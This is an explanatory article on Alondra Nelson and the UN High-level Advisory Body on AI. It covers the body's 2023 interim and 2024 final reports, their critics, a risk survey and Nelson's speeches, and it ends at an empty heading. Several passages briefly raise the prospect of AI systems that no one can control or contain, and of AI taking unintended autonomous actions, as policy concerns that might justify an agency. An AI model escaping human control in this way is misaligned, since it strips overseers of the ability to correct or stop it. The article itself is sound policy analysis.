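# Alondra Nelson and the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence

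## Nelson's appointment and the interim report, 2023 to early 2024

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, for twelve months. He asked them to recommend how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) internationally, meaning which rules and shared institutions it needs beyond each country's own. The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. One of the 39 experts was Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who had run the White House science office for eight months of 2022.

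Nelson holds a chair at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. She studies science, medicine and racial inequality, and her book *The Social Life of DNA* (2016) examines the use of genetic ancestry testing in arguments about slavery and reparations. She joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021 and led its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, non-binding guidance that the office released in October 2022. The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system is in use, and a human alternative for people who need one. It covered what Americans should be able to expect, while the UN was considering which tasks states should take on together and through which organisations.

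### How the Advisory Body came about

The idea dates from 2020, when the United Nations published Guterres's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. In it, he said he intended to set up a "multi-stakeholder" advisory body on AI, whose members would be member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. By the time he acted on the plan three years later, it had changed. The call for nominations, the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asked for individual experts, who could nominate themselves. They would serve in a personal capacity, so the body could only advise, whereas a body of states might have begun to negotiate.

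The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives more than 2,000 nominations, while the UN AI Advisory Body's slide deck *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) gives at least 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The other members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, officials from the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Germany and Singapore, academics from China, Russia and South Africa, and the Pakistani digital rights campaigner Nighat Dad.

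The Advisory Body's terms of reference, printed in its interim report, set two deadlines. A high-level analysis of options for international governance was due by 31 December 2023, and a second report was due by 31 August 2024. The second could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. The terms also required the body to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". These instructions were in tension, because an agency with any real power would have to limit some of those prerogatives. Donors funded the body outside the regular UN budget, and it had a small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who was also a member.

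The advisory body's members first met online on 27 October 2023, gathered in New York on 7 and 8 December, and released the interim report on 21 December, eight weeks after the launch. They divided the work among five groups, covering opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability, alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres said that their recommendations would feed into negotiations on the proposed Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024.

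### Whom Nelson represented

Nelson's employers described her seat in terms that the UN did not use. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson Named to U.N. High-Level Advisory Body on AI* (2023) calls her "the United States representative". The Center for American Progress, where she is a senior fellow, used the more careful "a U.S. member" in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Named as U.S. Member of New U.N. Advisory Body* (2023). But the think tank's president, Patrick Gaspard, added that she was the right person "to represent American interests". Both announcements state that she would serve in her personal capacity.

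The wording has some basis, because the Biden administration nominated her through the State Department. Nomination by a member state was one of two routes onto the Advisory Body, along with a public call, but it conferred no mandate to speak for a government. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) also lists two other people under "United States", Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The country labels do not follow employers either, since Manyika of Google appears under Zimbabwe and Murati of OpenAI under Albania. The evidence supports calling Nelson "a US-nominated expert", but not much more.

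Nelson's share in the writing is harder to establish. The interim report lists the working groups but not their members, and it credits no passage to any individual. It carries a notice that the text represents "a majority consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Her name in the list of members is therefore good evidence that she broadly agreed with the report, but not of her view on any single sentence. The passages on discrimination need not reflect her work on the Blueprint, because Guterres had asked for human-rights-based AI in 2020, before she entered the White House.

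### What the interim report found

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) starts from what its members called a "global governance deficit". A few companies in even fewer states develop AI and collect most of the rewards. The harms are also spread unevenly, and national rules mostly apply only within each country.

As examples of AI's opportunities, the members cited flood warnings that already covered more than 80 countries and protein-structure tools with over a million users in drug research. They doubted that markets alone would spread such benefits. Rich states and large technology companies held the data, computing power and talent, and some 2.6 billion people still had no internet access. The members therefore suggested a "distributed-CERN", a network of shared research facilities modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, and libraries of adaptable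 AI models that would work like generic medicines.

The members declined to draw up a full list of risks, which they thought "a fool's errand" with a technology that changes so quickly. They sorted risks by who or what could be hurt: individuals, groups, society, the economy, larger systems such as finance and the environment, and shared values. This keeps a policy discussion focused on victims but does little to rank dangers, and the members acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to assess them. They were firm that machines should not target and harm people autonomously. They recorded the worry that uncontrollable AI might threaten humanity's existence, and noted that experts dispute it. They also counted "missed uses" as a risk, such as when excess caution keeps a useful teaching tool from children who have no decent school.

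Five guiding principles follow:

1. Govern AI inclusively, for the benefit of all. Every country should be able to take part, and communities that technology has historically excluded need active help to do so.
2. Govern it in the public interest. Self-regulation is not enough, and member states should enforce binding norms.
3. Build AI governance together with data governance, and promote data commons, pools of data open to many users for public purposes.
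4. Make governance universal, networked and rooted in "adaptive multi-stakeholder collaboration".
5. Anchor it in the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 targets that UN members set for 2030.

### Functions before institutions

The longest part of the recommendations covers governance functions, the jobs that some institution must do. The members described these first and left the choice of institution for later, an approach they called "form follows function". They had looked at eleven existing organisations, from the nuclear inspectorate to the body that coordinates internet addresses, and concluded that AI has too many uses and interested parties for any one of them to serve as a template. They had also compared nine current initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's rules on AI services,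 to find what was missing. A single institution or a network could then fill the gaps.

The approach was convenient as well as logical. Eight weeks was too short to settle whether the world needed a new AI agency, and a list of jobs let members who disagreed about that sign the same document. But under the fourth principle they wrote that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure", which partly answers the question they were postponing.

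They arranged seven functions from soft to hard, and gave estimates of how long the component tasks would take to set up.

| Function | Existing bodies or practices cited | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make different countries' rules work together | UNESCO, International Telecommunication Union | 6–24 months |
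| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk management | National AI safety institutes, linked in a network | 12–24 months |
| 4. Ease beneficial use across borders | Financial Action Task Force, SWIFT payments network | 12–24 months |
| 5. Share talent, computing power and data | CERN and other joint laboratories | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | International Atomic Energy Agency, World Health Organization | Over 36 months |
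| 7. Secure compliance and accountability | Human rights peer review, World Trade Organization | 24 to over 36 months |

Scientific assessment comes first because policymakers had no authoritative, independent account of where AI was heading. The members wanted something like the IPCC, which reviews climate science for governments, but much faster, reporting perhaps every six months. Such a body would need agreements with companies on access to information. The members described their own group as "in a way the start" of this process.

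The next two functions deal with fragmentation. A Global AI Governance Framework, endorsed at the UN, would help countries align their rules with each other and with international norms. It might need an international agreement. Common standards would keep national safety institutes from diverging, although the members warned against pursuing technical compatibility faster than norms developed.

Functions four and five are about access. A start-up in a poorer country needs shared standards for testing and data exchange, and workable liability rules, before it can sell across borders. Researchers and social entrepreneurs there also need computing power and datasets to build their own models, and the analogy with joint laboratories applies to this need.

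The hardest functions come last. For emergencies, the members suggested a "techno-prudential" model, based on how central banks watch for threats to the whole financial system, and their list of tasks includes "off-switches". On compliance, they wrote only that they "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding global norms. This is weaker than the second principle, which says binding norms are needed, although the principle refers to enforcement by member states and the function to global rules. They estimated that enforcement was more than three years away.

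### Kaye's criticism and what changed

The most searching early review came from David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, published in February 2024, Kaye (2024) thought the members were right to start from rules that all UN states have already accepted and to make the concentration of power a central concern. He also welcomed their attention to present harms in a debate full of science-fiction scenarios. But he found that the report's remedies did not match its own diagnosis.

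Kaye's sharpest question was, "if concentration is the problem, why is interoperability the solution?" Compatible rules suit multinational companies, but a country may have good reason to take its own approach to data protection, and Kaye could not find an argument against this. The members also did not consider competition law, the usual tool against concentrated economic power. The fourth function offers a partial answer, since common standards help small firms in poor countries reach foreign markets, but the members never weighed that gain against the loss of regulatory freedom.

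Kaye also thought the human rights language was too thin to use. The interim report does not mention the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which had already worked on AI, or cite the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. Its principle on data calls for both privacy and wider data use but gives no rule for when they conflict. He found little on AI's own energy demand, which is slightly harsh, since the members raised it briefly in several places.

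Kaye thought "management-consultant speak" about participation hid a gap, since multi-stakeholder "collaboration" promises less than multi-stakeholder governance. He wanted civil society, academics and technical experts to have accredited seats in any new forum and to be able to chair its bodies. In April, two civil society organisations, GPD and ECNL (2024), called on the UN to carry out a thorough human rights impact assessment and publish the findings before creating any new AI institution.

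Some of this is in the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). OHCHR now appears as a source of expertise on human rights accountability and of staff for a proposed UN AI office, though this is well short of the central role Kaye had asked for. The environment now has its own heading among the risks, covering energy, water and rare minerals. It is impossible to tell whether Kaye caused either change, because the Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions in between.

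The larger objections had less effect on the final report. It repeated the five principles almost word for word. It also kept interoperability and added two reasons for it: it would prevent regulatory races to the bottom and reduce "regulatory friction across borders". Kaye had been suspicious of interoperability because reducing this friction would benefit multinationals. None of the report's seven recommendations relies on competition law. In the policy forum it proposed, companies and civil society would supply "expertise and inputs" in a separate part of each session from the part led by governments.

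## The final report and its seven recommendations, September 2024

The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* recalled that Guterres had said he would welcome a new UN agency for AI and had suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The members proposed something much smaller, with seven recommendations for filling the gaps between existing efforts and a modest office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the work. As with the interim report, Nelson's name on the list of members shows only that she broadly agreed.

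### The consultations and the risk survey

The members spent the first half of 2024 gathering reactions to their interim report. They held 18 "deep dives", expert discussions of a single subject, with more than 500 participants. Three covered peace and security, and others covered children, agriculture, gender, intellectual property and faith. Over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written submissions. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) puts the total number of people involved at over 2,000.

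The members also wanted numbers, so the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed experts for them from 13 to 25 May 2024. It invited people from its own and the members' networks, including participants in the deep dives, and then used referrals to reach regions that such exercises often miss. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel as well as western Europe. The respondents included 191 men and 155 women, and 127 of the 348 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

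The main question was how concerned they were, from 1 to 5, that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. Respondents then rated 14 kinds of harm, of which these are the top six and the bottom two:

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Mean, Western group | Mean, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
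| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
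| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The UN AI Advisory Body calls this a "strong, balanced global sample". It is well balanced by region, but the organisers recruited it through their own contacts and published no response rate, so the percentages do not represent AI experts in general. The "concern" scores also combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The 18-month horizon matters a great deal for the last two rows, because someone who expected humans to lose control of AI in 2035 could still have given a low score in May 2024.

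Comparisons between groups are more useful. The members concluded that who participates affects which risks reach the agenda, and used this to argue for wider regional representation. The data support the general conclusion better than the argument about regions. Most regional differences are under a fifth of a point, whereas women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, by 0.63 points on human rights violations and 0.60 on discrimination.

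A second survey of 121 experts covered the benefits of AI. About 46 per cent thought AI was likely to bring major progress on the SDGs within three years in richer countries, but only 21 per cent expected this in poorer ones. The survey closed on 21 August, ten days before the report was due, so it probably had little influence on the recommendations.

### Gaps in representation, coordination and implementation

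To measure representation, the members took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted which of the 193 member states had joined each one. The sample consists of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and of the G20 (both 2019)
- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–24)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
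- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

Seven countries were party to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries were party to none. These included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in eastern Europe and no Western state.

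The figure of seven countries partly reflects which initiatives were counted. One was a G7 statement, and the seven are the G7's members, so it would have been hard for any other country to qualify. The figure of 118 is more reliable, although it depends on leaving out UN instruments such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It also counts states rather than people, and China, India and Brazil are not among the 118 because they took part through the G20. Still, most governments had endorsed none of these texts. The advisory body's members thought this unfair, and also impractical because companies can move to places with weaker rules and incidents in one country can start with decisions in another.

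Coordination is lacking both between these initiatives and within the UN. The members listed 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, including the conventions on children's rights and biological weapons, but they were written for other purposes. Another 29 documents deal specifically with AI, but none is binding. Each agency works within its own field and with its own set of ministries, so no one has a complete view of the subject.

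The members used the term "implementation gap" for commitments that governments and companies make without the follow-up, money or skills to carry them out. They noted that no global fund was dedicated to building AI capacity.

This way of organising the problem drew the most substantial criticism of the report. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) objects that the members had abandoned their earlier "form follows function" approach. The civil society group thought the result was closer to a "plug-in" for the existing patchwork than the ambitious intervention it had expected, and regretted the loss of the interim report's emphasis on aligning countries' norms. The criticism is largely right. The final report reprints the seven governance functions but makes no separate recommendation for the two hardest, emergency monitoring and compliance. The members respond that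 their consultations confirmed the need for the functions in general, but that the feedback on the hardest ones was that states would first have to agree on treaty obligations.

### The proposed scientific panel

The first recommendation is an independent international scientific panel on AI. The Advisory Body suggested 30 to 50 experts from many disciplines, serving voluntarily and in a personal capacity for an initial three to five years. Governments could nominate candidates and individuals could nominate themselves, as they had for the Advisory Body. The panel would meet online and perhaps twice a year in person, with working groups on particular themes. It would reach its conclusions independently, with support from UN staff.

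It would have three products:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, setting out where scientists agree and where they need more research
- quarterly digests on how AI could help to achieve the SDGs
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, such as a new risk or a serious gap in governance

The panel would mostly collect and interpret existing research. Its main purpose is to reduce the advantage that companies with expensive laboratories have over everyone else in knowing what AI can do. This is a good reason to have a panel, but the Advisory Body gave it no power to obtain unpublished information, so it would depend on companies to share it voluntarily.

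The IPCC's scientists review the published literature, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full round takes years, but governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. The advisory body's members wanted a similar shared scientific basis without the government approval, and they warned against copying the IPCC or any other precedent directly.

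The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, had recommended nearly the opposite a month earlier. It argued that no single body can be inclusive, fast and scientifically rigorous at once, because broad participation slows the work and reliance on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest findings, which companies hold privately. It therefore recommended that the UN do what it does best and produce periodic reports with "deep involvement from member states", which would give the findings political legitimacy. Other groups would do the rest of the work.

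The Advisory Body's design gives up some of that legitimacy for speed and independence. Yet independent experts were already writing an international report on the safety of advanced AI, which the UK government had commissioned, and the members proposed to build on it. A UN panel could add a wider range of countries and subjects. It is less clear whether governments would feel bound by its findings, since they would have no part in approving them.

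### The proposed policy dialogue

The second recommendation is a twice-yearly UN meeting on AI governance, held alongside existing gatherings in New York, Geneva and cities in the global South. One meeting might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. The participants could be all member states, a smaller rotating group with regional balance, or some combination of the two depending on the subject.

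Participants in the proposed policy dialogue would have four tasks. They would share good practice that respects human rights, seek common ways to implement governance measures so that national systems can work together, voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's ability to respond, and discuss the scientific panel's reports. The members likened the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences, but those conferences negotiate under a treaty, and the dialogue would have neither a treaty nor a mandate to write one. The members acknowledged this and called global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable", given how far states' interests diverge.

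The members said side workshops could address harder subjects, such as thresholds for reporting incidents, limits on openly releasing the most advanced models, and the use of competition law against concentrated power. In a footnote, they added a possible debate on banning AI systems that no one can contain or control.

Discussion among rivals requires shared norms, which the members looked for in international human rights law. Of their five guiding principles, the one that ties AI governance to the UN Charter and human rights had the strongest support in the consultations from governments, companies, academics and civil society. The General Assembly had also unanimously adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024. This agreement is an advantage because no one has to negotiate new values first. But a government can easily endorse human rights in general, and a forum for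 sharing good practice would rarely force anyone to say how a right applies to a particular system. For this reason, Global Partners Digital wanted existing human rights standards and bodies to have a much firmer place.

Rivalry between the United States and China is the larger obstacle. In a March 2024 working paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that strategic competition would probably constrain any new international institutions for AI. It described the American approach to digital policy as market-driven, the European as rights-driven and the Chinese as state-driven. The advisory body's members recognized the problem, writing of "intense geopolitical competition", and argued that regular contact between countries that disagree builds confidence and keeps lines of communication open for a crisis. That is plausible if the forum's role is modest, which is probably the best argument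 for keeping it that way.

It depends on both powers taking part seriously. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected the Trump administration's hostility to global AI governance to increase China's influence within international organisations, though those organisations might matter less. In that case, wide membership would not make up for the absence of the United States.

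Another concern is whether the UN can keep pace with AI. In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Joshua Meltzer of the Brookings Institution and colleagues (2024) responded to the interim report by arguing that global governance must be distributed among many bodies and develop by repeated adjustment. The same four went further in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), arguing that only networked forms of cooperation can respond to the pace of AI, and opposing their consolidation. The Advisory Body also called its approach "networked", so the disagreement is mainly about where the UN belongs in the network, which the Body placed it at the centre of as an "enabling connector". But two meetings a year would be slow for a technology whose development 74 per cent of the surveyed experts expected to speed up.

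### Standards, capacity, money and data

The third recommendation is an AI standards exchange, which addresses the coordination gap. International technical bodies had published three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but common terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, assess them and point out what is missing, but the UN would not write standards itself.

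The next two proposals are about implementation. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres, ideally one or two in each region, that offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs. A global fund for AI would pay for much of this. The members knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run, and they acknowledged that a fund could not cover such bills for everyone. They wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", for instance with shared computers for small and medium-sized models that could advise farmers in their own language.

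They estimated that this would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which is less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. The UN's fundraising record is not encouraging. Its Joint SDG Fund, which supports development projects of all kinds, had $57.7 million from donors in 2023, and the private sector had contributed $83,155 in total since 2017.

These figures support the objections of Scott Timcke, a researcher at the African think tank Research ICT Africa. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, Timcke (2024) argued that the members had paid too little attention to AI's material basis: where the data centres are, whose laws apply to them and who controls them. He thought appeals to shared commitments would not settle these matters. He also found redistribution "a distant consideration" and saw no concerted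 effort to direct investment to the global South. The fund is intended as such an effort, as Timcke acknowledges in his own summary of the report. But it relies on voluntary contributions, and the members proposed no levy or other obligation on the companies and countries that gain most from AI.

Global Partners Digital had a different objection. It wanted institutions to monitor risks and harmonise standards before anyone widened access to AI. The members instead planned to build risk assessment and safety testing into the shared training facilities. Their plan seems more practical, since poorer countries would have little reason to join a system that offered them rules before computers.

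The sixth recommendation, a global AI data framework, concerns the data developers use to train models. The members described the market for these data as a "wild west" of secretive collection and exclusive contracts. Many countries hardly appear in the data. For example, about half of the leading health-care datasets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. A UN body, such as the Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws for commerce, would start a process to agree on definitions, standards for recording where data come from, and template contracts. The framework would also promote data trusts, in which trustees manage access to pooled data on terms the owners set. It would create no new legal rights over data, and its outcomes need not be binding.

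### An AI office in the UN Secretariat

The last recommendation is to create a small AI office that would report to the Secretary-General and advise him. It would also support the panel and the dialogue and help set up the other bodies. Some of its staff would be on loan from other UN agencies. The members argued that one office would cost less than separate support for each body and would let the UN "speak with one voice".

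Digital policy at the UN has long been spread over many organisations and forums, which are each imperfect but together give civil society several ways in. Global Partners Digital worried that a single office, probably in New York, could close some of them. The members asked the office to work with civil society and academia and to cooperate with other institutions in a "hub and spoke" manner. This does not answer the objection, because they did not give outsiders any guaranteed role in running the office.

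The office was also to focus on civilian uses of AI. Timcke called the decision to leave weapons aside "a significant error" after a decade of advances on the battlefield. The criticism is accurate for the seven recommendations but unfair to the report as a whole, in which the members repeated that machines should not target people autonomously and urged states to follow up on calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. However, they did not give any of their proposed institutions responsibility for the issue.

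### Why the members did not propose an agency

The terms of reference had allowed for a new agency, and some people in the consultations asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth". Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* made this case most fully in April 2024, proposing a UN agency with regulatory authority to help decide which AI products may go on the market. The members considered an agency but declined to recommend one for the time being.

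Their reasons were partly political. They found that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and they wanted proposals that could be working within a year. They also thought that no one had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Such an agency would need international obligations to enforce, which did not exist.

The usual comparison with nuclear energy did not persuade the members either. Under the IAEA, countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guaranteeing not to use it for weapons. Inspectors can check this because nuclear programmes need particular materials, which are unevenly distributed and largely under state control, and because the weapons are costly and hard to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither costly nor hard to hide. Civil aviation was a poor match too, since regulators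 can tell civilian aircraft from military ones far more easily than they can separate civilian and military uses of a general-purpose model. The members were more hopeful about the example of finance, where the Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering without a treaty and relies on damage to the reputation of those who fail to comply.

They did name conditions under which states might need something stronger:

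- the prospect of AI systems that no one can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that no one can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024

An agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. Until then, the scientific panel would follow developments and could commission research on the question. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said at the launch that the members were "not saying that we would never need something like that", ABC News reported.

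The members warned that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge, yet all three conditions in their plan are events that states would have to wait for. They did not say how to measure these conditions, and they left member states to decide whether to begin. They had earlier expected such functions to take more than three years to set up, so the panel, which depends on companies for its newest information, would have to give warning years before the danger.

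The same caution explains the report's focus on near-term risks. The members had met people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared human extinction, and they wrote that they did not know which future was more likely. They chose to concentrate on what they considered scientifically grounded, which made agreement easier among 39 people who included AI executives and human rights advocates. But their survey covered only the following 18 months, so it gave them no evidence that the longer-term dangers, which would prompt the agency's creation, were small.

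## Nelson's public comments on global AI governance, 2023 to 2026

Nelson has seldom spoken publicly for the Advisory Body. Her main comments on its reports are a few remarks to *Wired* in September 2024 and a talk in Vietnam four months later. In her other speeches and interviews, she mostly argues about what AI governance is for and who should take part in it, and says little about which international institutions should carry it out.

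### Bletchley and "thick alignment"

In an interview with *Foreign Policy* around June 2023, before Guterres appointed her to the advisory body, Nelson argued that governments should set the limits on AI instead of leaving this to Microsoft, OpenAI and their competitors. She also warned that the United States had to find ways to work with China on the most serious risks.

Nelson lectured at Oxford on 19 October 2023, a week before the Advisory Body's launch. The British government was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she began with what AI could do for science, blind people and farmers. She then called AI safety researchers' approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, "much too narrow".

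Nelson's alternative is "thick alignment", a term she was using by June 2023, according to an attendee's notes, *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023). She took the idea from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that a "thin" description records only what people do, while a "thick" one also explains what it means to them. In her view, alignment is thin when researchers treat it as the technical task of encoding values in a model. It becomes thick when they also study how people use the system, who profits from it and who has power over whom, and when the people affected take part. Her example in Nelson and Green (2026), *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, is a chatbot that has passed its developer's safety tests but that lonely teenagers then use as a companion or therapist, sometimes with terrible results. This connects her view of safety to her view of governance, because if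 a system's safety depends on its social setting, its developers cannot guarantee it alone, and who makes decisions about AI becomes part of the safety problem. But public participation does not replace the technical work, since a society that agrees on what it wants from a model still needs engineers who can make the model behave that way.

Nelson attended the Bletchley summit. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge expected her presence to give "sociotechnical approaches" a good hearing, but she does not seem to have made a public statement there. The Oxford lecture is therefore the best guide to her thinking at the time. Her *Foreign Affairs* article the following January, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), was subtitled "Focus on Its Possibilities, Not Its Perils". She had opened the Oxford lecture with the same emphasis.

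### Comments to *Wired* on the final report

*Wired* covered the final report on the day of its release, in *The United Nations Wants to Treat AI With the Same Urgency as Climate Change* (2024). Nelson told the magazine that the international community now agreed that AI brings opportunities as well as harms and risks. She noticed "a sense of urgency" and thought that government leaders could cooperate on important issues. But she said that for the UN and its member states, "the devil will be in the details of implementation."

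She was right about the agreement, though it committed nobody to much. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by the United States, and in July it adopted a Chinese one that emphasised cooperation and wide access to the technology. Every member state accepted both, because supporting one did not mean giving up anything in the other. Meltzer of Brookings, whom the magazine also interviewed, expected the United States and China to remain divided over privacy and the values that AI should embody. That is compatible with Nelson's view, since governments can recognise the same dangers and still disagree about what to do.

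Her remark about implementation is consistent with the report, which left many choices to member states. She did not tell *Wired* which details mattered most or what would count as success. She also discussed the report on a panel with Manyika, Artigas and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*.

### The talk in Vietnam

Nelson gave a longer account on 11 January 2025 at a Saigon International University conference. The university's journal published an adaptation that October as *Governing AI for Humanity: Reflections from the United Nations AI Advisory Body*.

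Nelson points to benefits AI already provides, such as software that predicts protein structures, navigation for visually impaired people and real-time crop monitoring. She argues that the technology does not guarantee such benefits, which depend on public trust because people who are wary of AI will not use it. To earn that trust, she says, governments and researchers have to involve the public, including the many people who think AI is too complicated for them.

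She also distinguished governance from regulation. She argued that people often hear "regulation" as punitive, whereas governance also includes technical standards, the professional norms of researchers and policies that describe the future a society wants. The distinction is useful for the Advisory Body's work because its members proposed hardly any binding rules, but it can also make weak measures seem stronger than they are. A professional norm may guide a conscientious researcher, but it doesn't entitle someone harmed by an AI system to compensation.

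The claim about trust also needs some qualification. Nelson cited a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the 2024 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which scepticism was highest in rich countries such as the United States, Britain and France. By that measure, distrust is a smaller obstacle in developing countries, where the Advisory Body had been more concerned about access. Distrust also does not always stop people from using AI. Nelson has pointed out that people confide in chatbots about intimate problems while surveys show high mistrust. Trust probably matters most where people can refuse a system or a public service needs their cooperation.

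Her summary of the UN reports is less reliable than her argument. Under the heading "Key Recommendations", the article lists the interim report's five guiding principles, then refers to "seven recommendations for governance functions" that one institution or a network could carry out. That phrase confuses the interim report's seven functions with the final report's seven recommendations.

The mix-up wrongly suggests that the members recommended institutions for emergency monitoring and compliance, when they had decided against proposing an agency for these tasks. The article also omits the global fund, the capacity development network and the data framework, which were probably the proposals of most interest to an audience in a developing country. The journal adapted the text from a presentation, so an editor may have made the mistake. The journal's Vietnamese abstract also wrongly describes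 Nelson as senior adviser on AI to the Secretary-General.

### "Three Fallacies", Paris, 10 February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Nelson was on its steering committee, and on the first evening she addressed a dinner that President Emmanuel Macron gave at the Élysée Palace for heads of state, chief executives and other guests, including US Vice President JD Vance. In *Three Fallacies*, Nelson (2025) described three mistaken ideas about AI, which she called "good-faith mistakes".

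Nelson disputed the idea that AI's purpose is efficiency and scale. She accepted that AI can speed up growth, raise productivity and help countries compete, but she called these functions, which do not determine whom the technology should serve. She thought it should serve people by improving their health, safety, dignity and opportunities. This is a moral claim that few governments would reject outright. An advocate of rapid growth could accept it and reply that growth is how AI will make people healthier and richer. Nelson's distinction does not refute that reply, but the advocate would still have to say who will receive the gains.

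She then denied that AI requires a trade-off between safety and progress, competition and collaboration, or rights and innovation, calling each "a false choice". She said that environmental standards had led to the catalytic converter, and that aviation rules had made aircraft safer and brought economies closer together. Researchers who shared their methods had made rapid advances in protein folding and climate modelling, she added, and work on aligning AI with human values had produced better models. She gave no separate example for rights and innovation.

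The last fallacy is that AI will inevitably bring great public benefits. Nelson argued that these benefits are not built into algorithms and that markets alone will not produce them. She concluded that leaders must steer the technology together with civil society, democratic institutions and the people whose lives it could change. Her premises support some kind of public direction, but they do not establish whether it should come from cities, national governments or the UN, which she did not mention. Her closing examples also fit this part of the argument poorly. She praised the printing press, the telephone and the internet for spreading knowledge and connecting people, but did not explain what governance had contributed to any of them.

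### Whether safety and progress conflict

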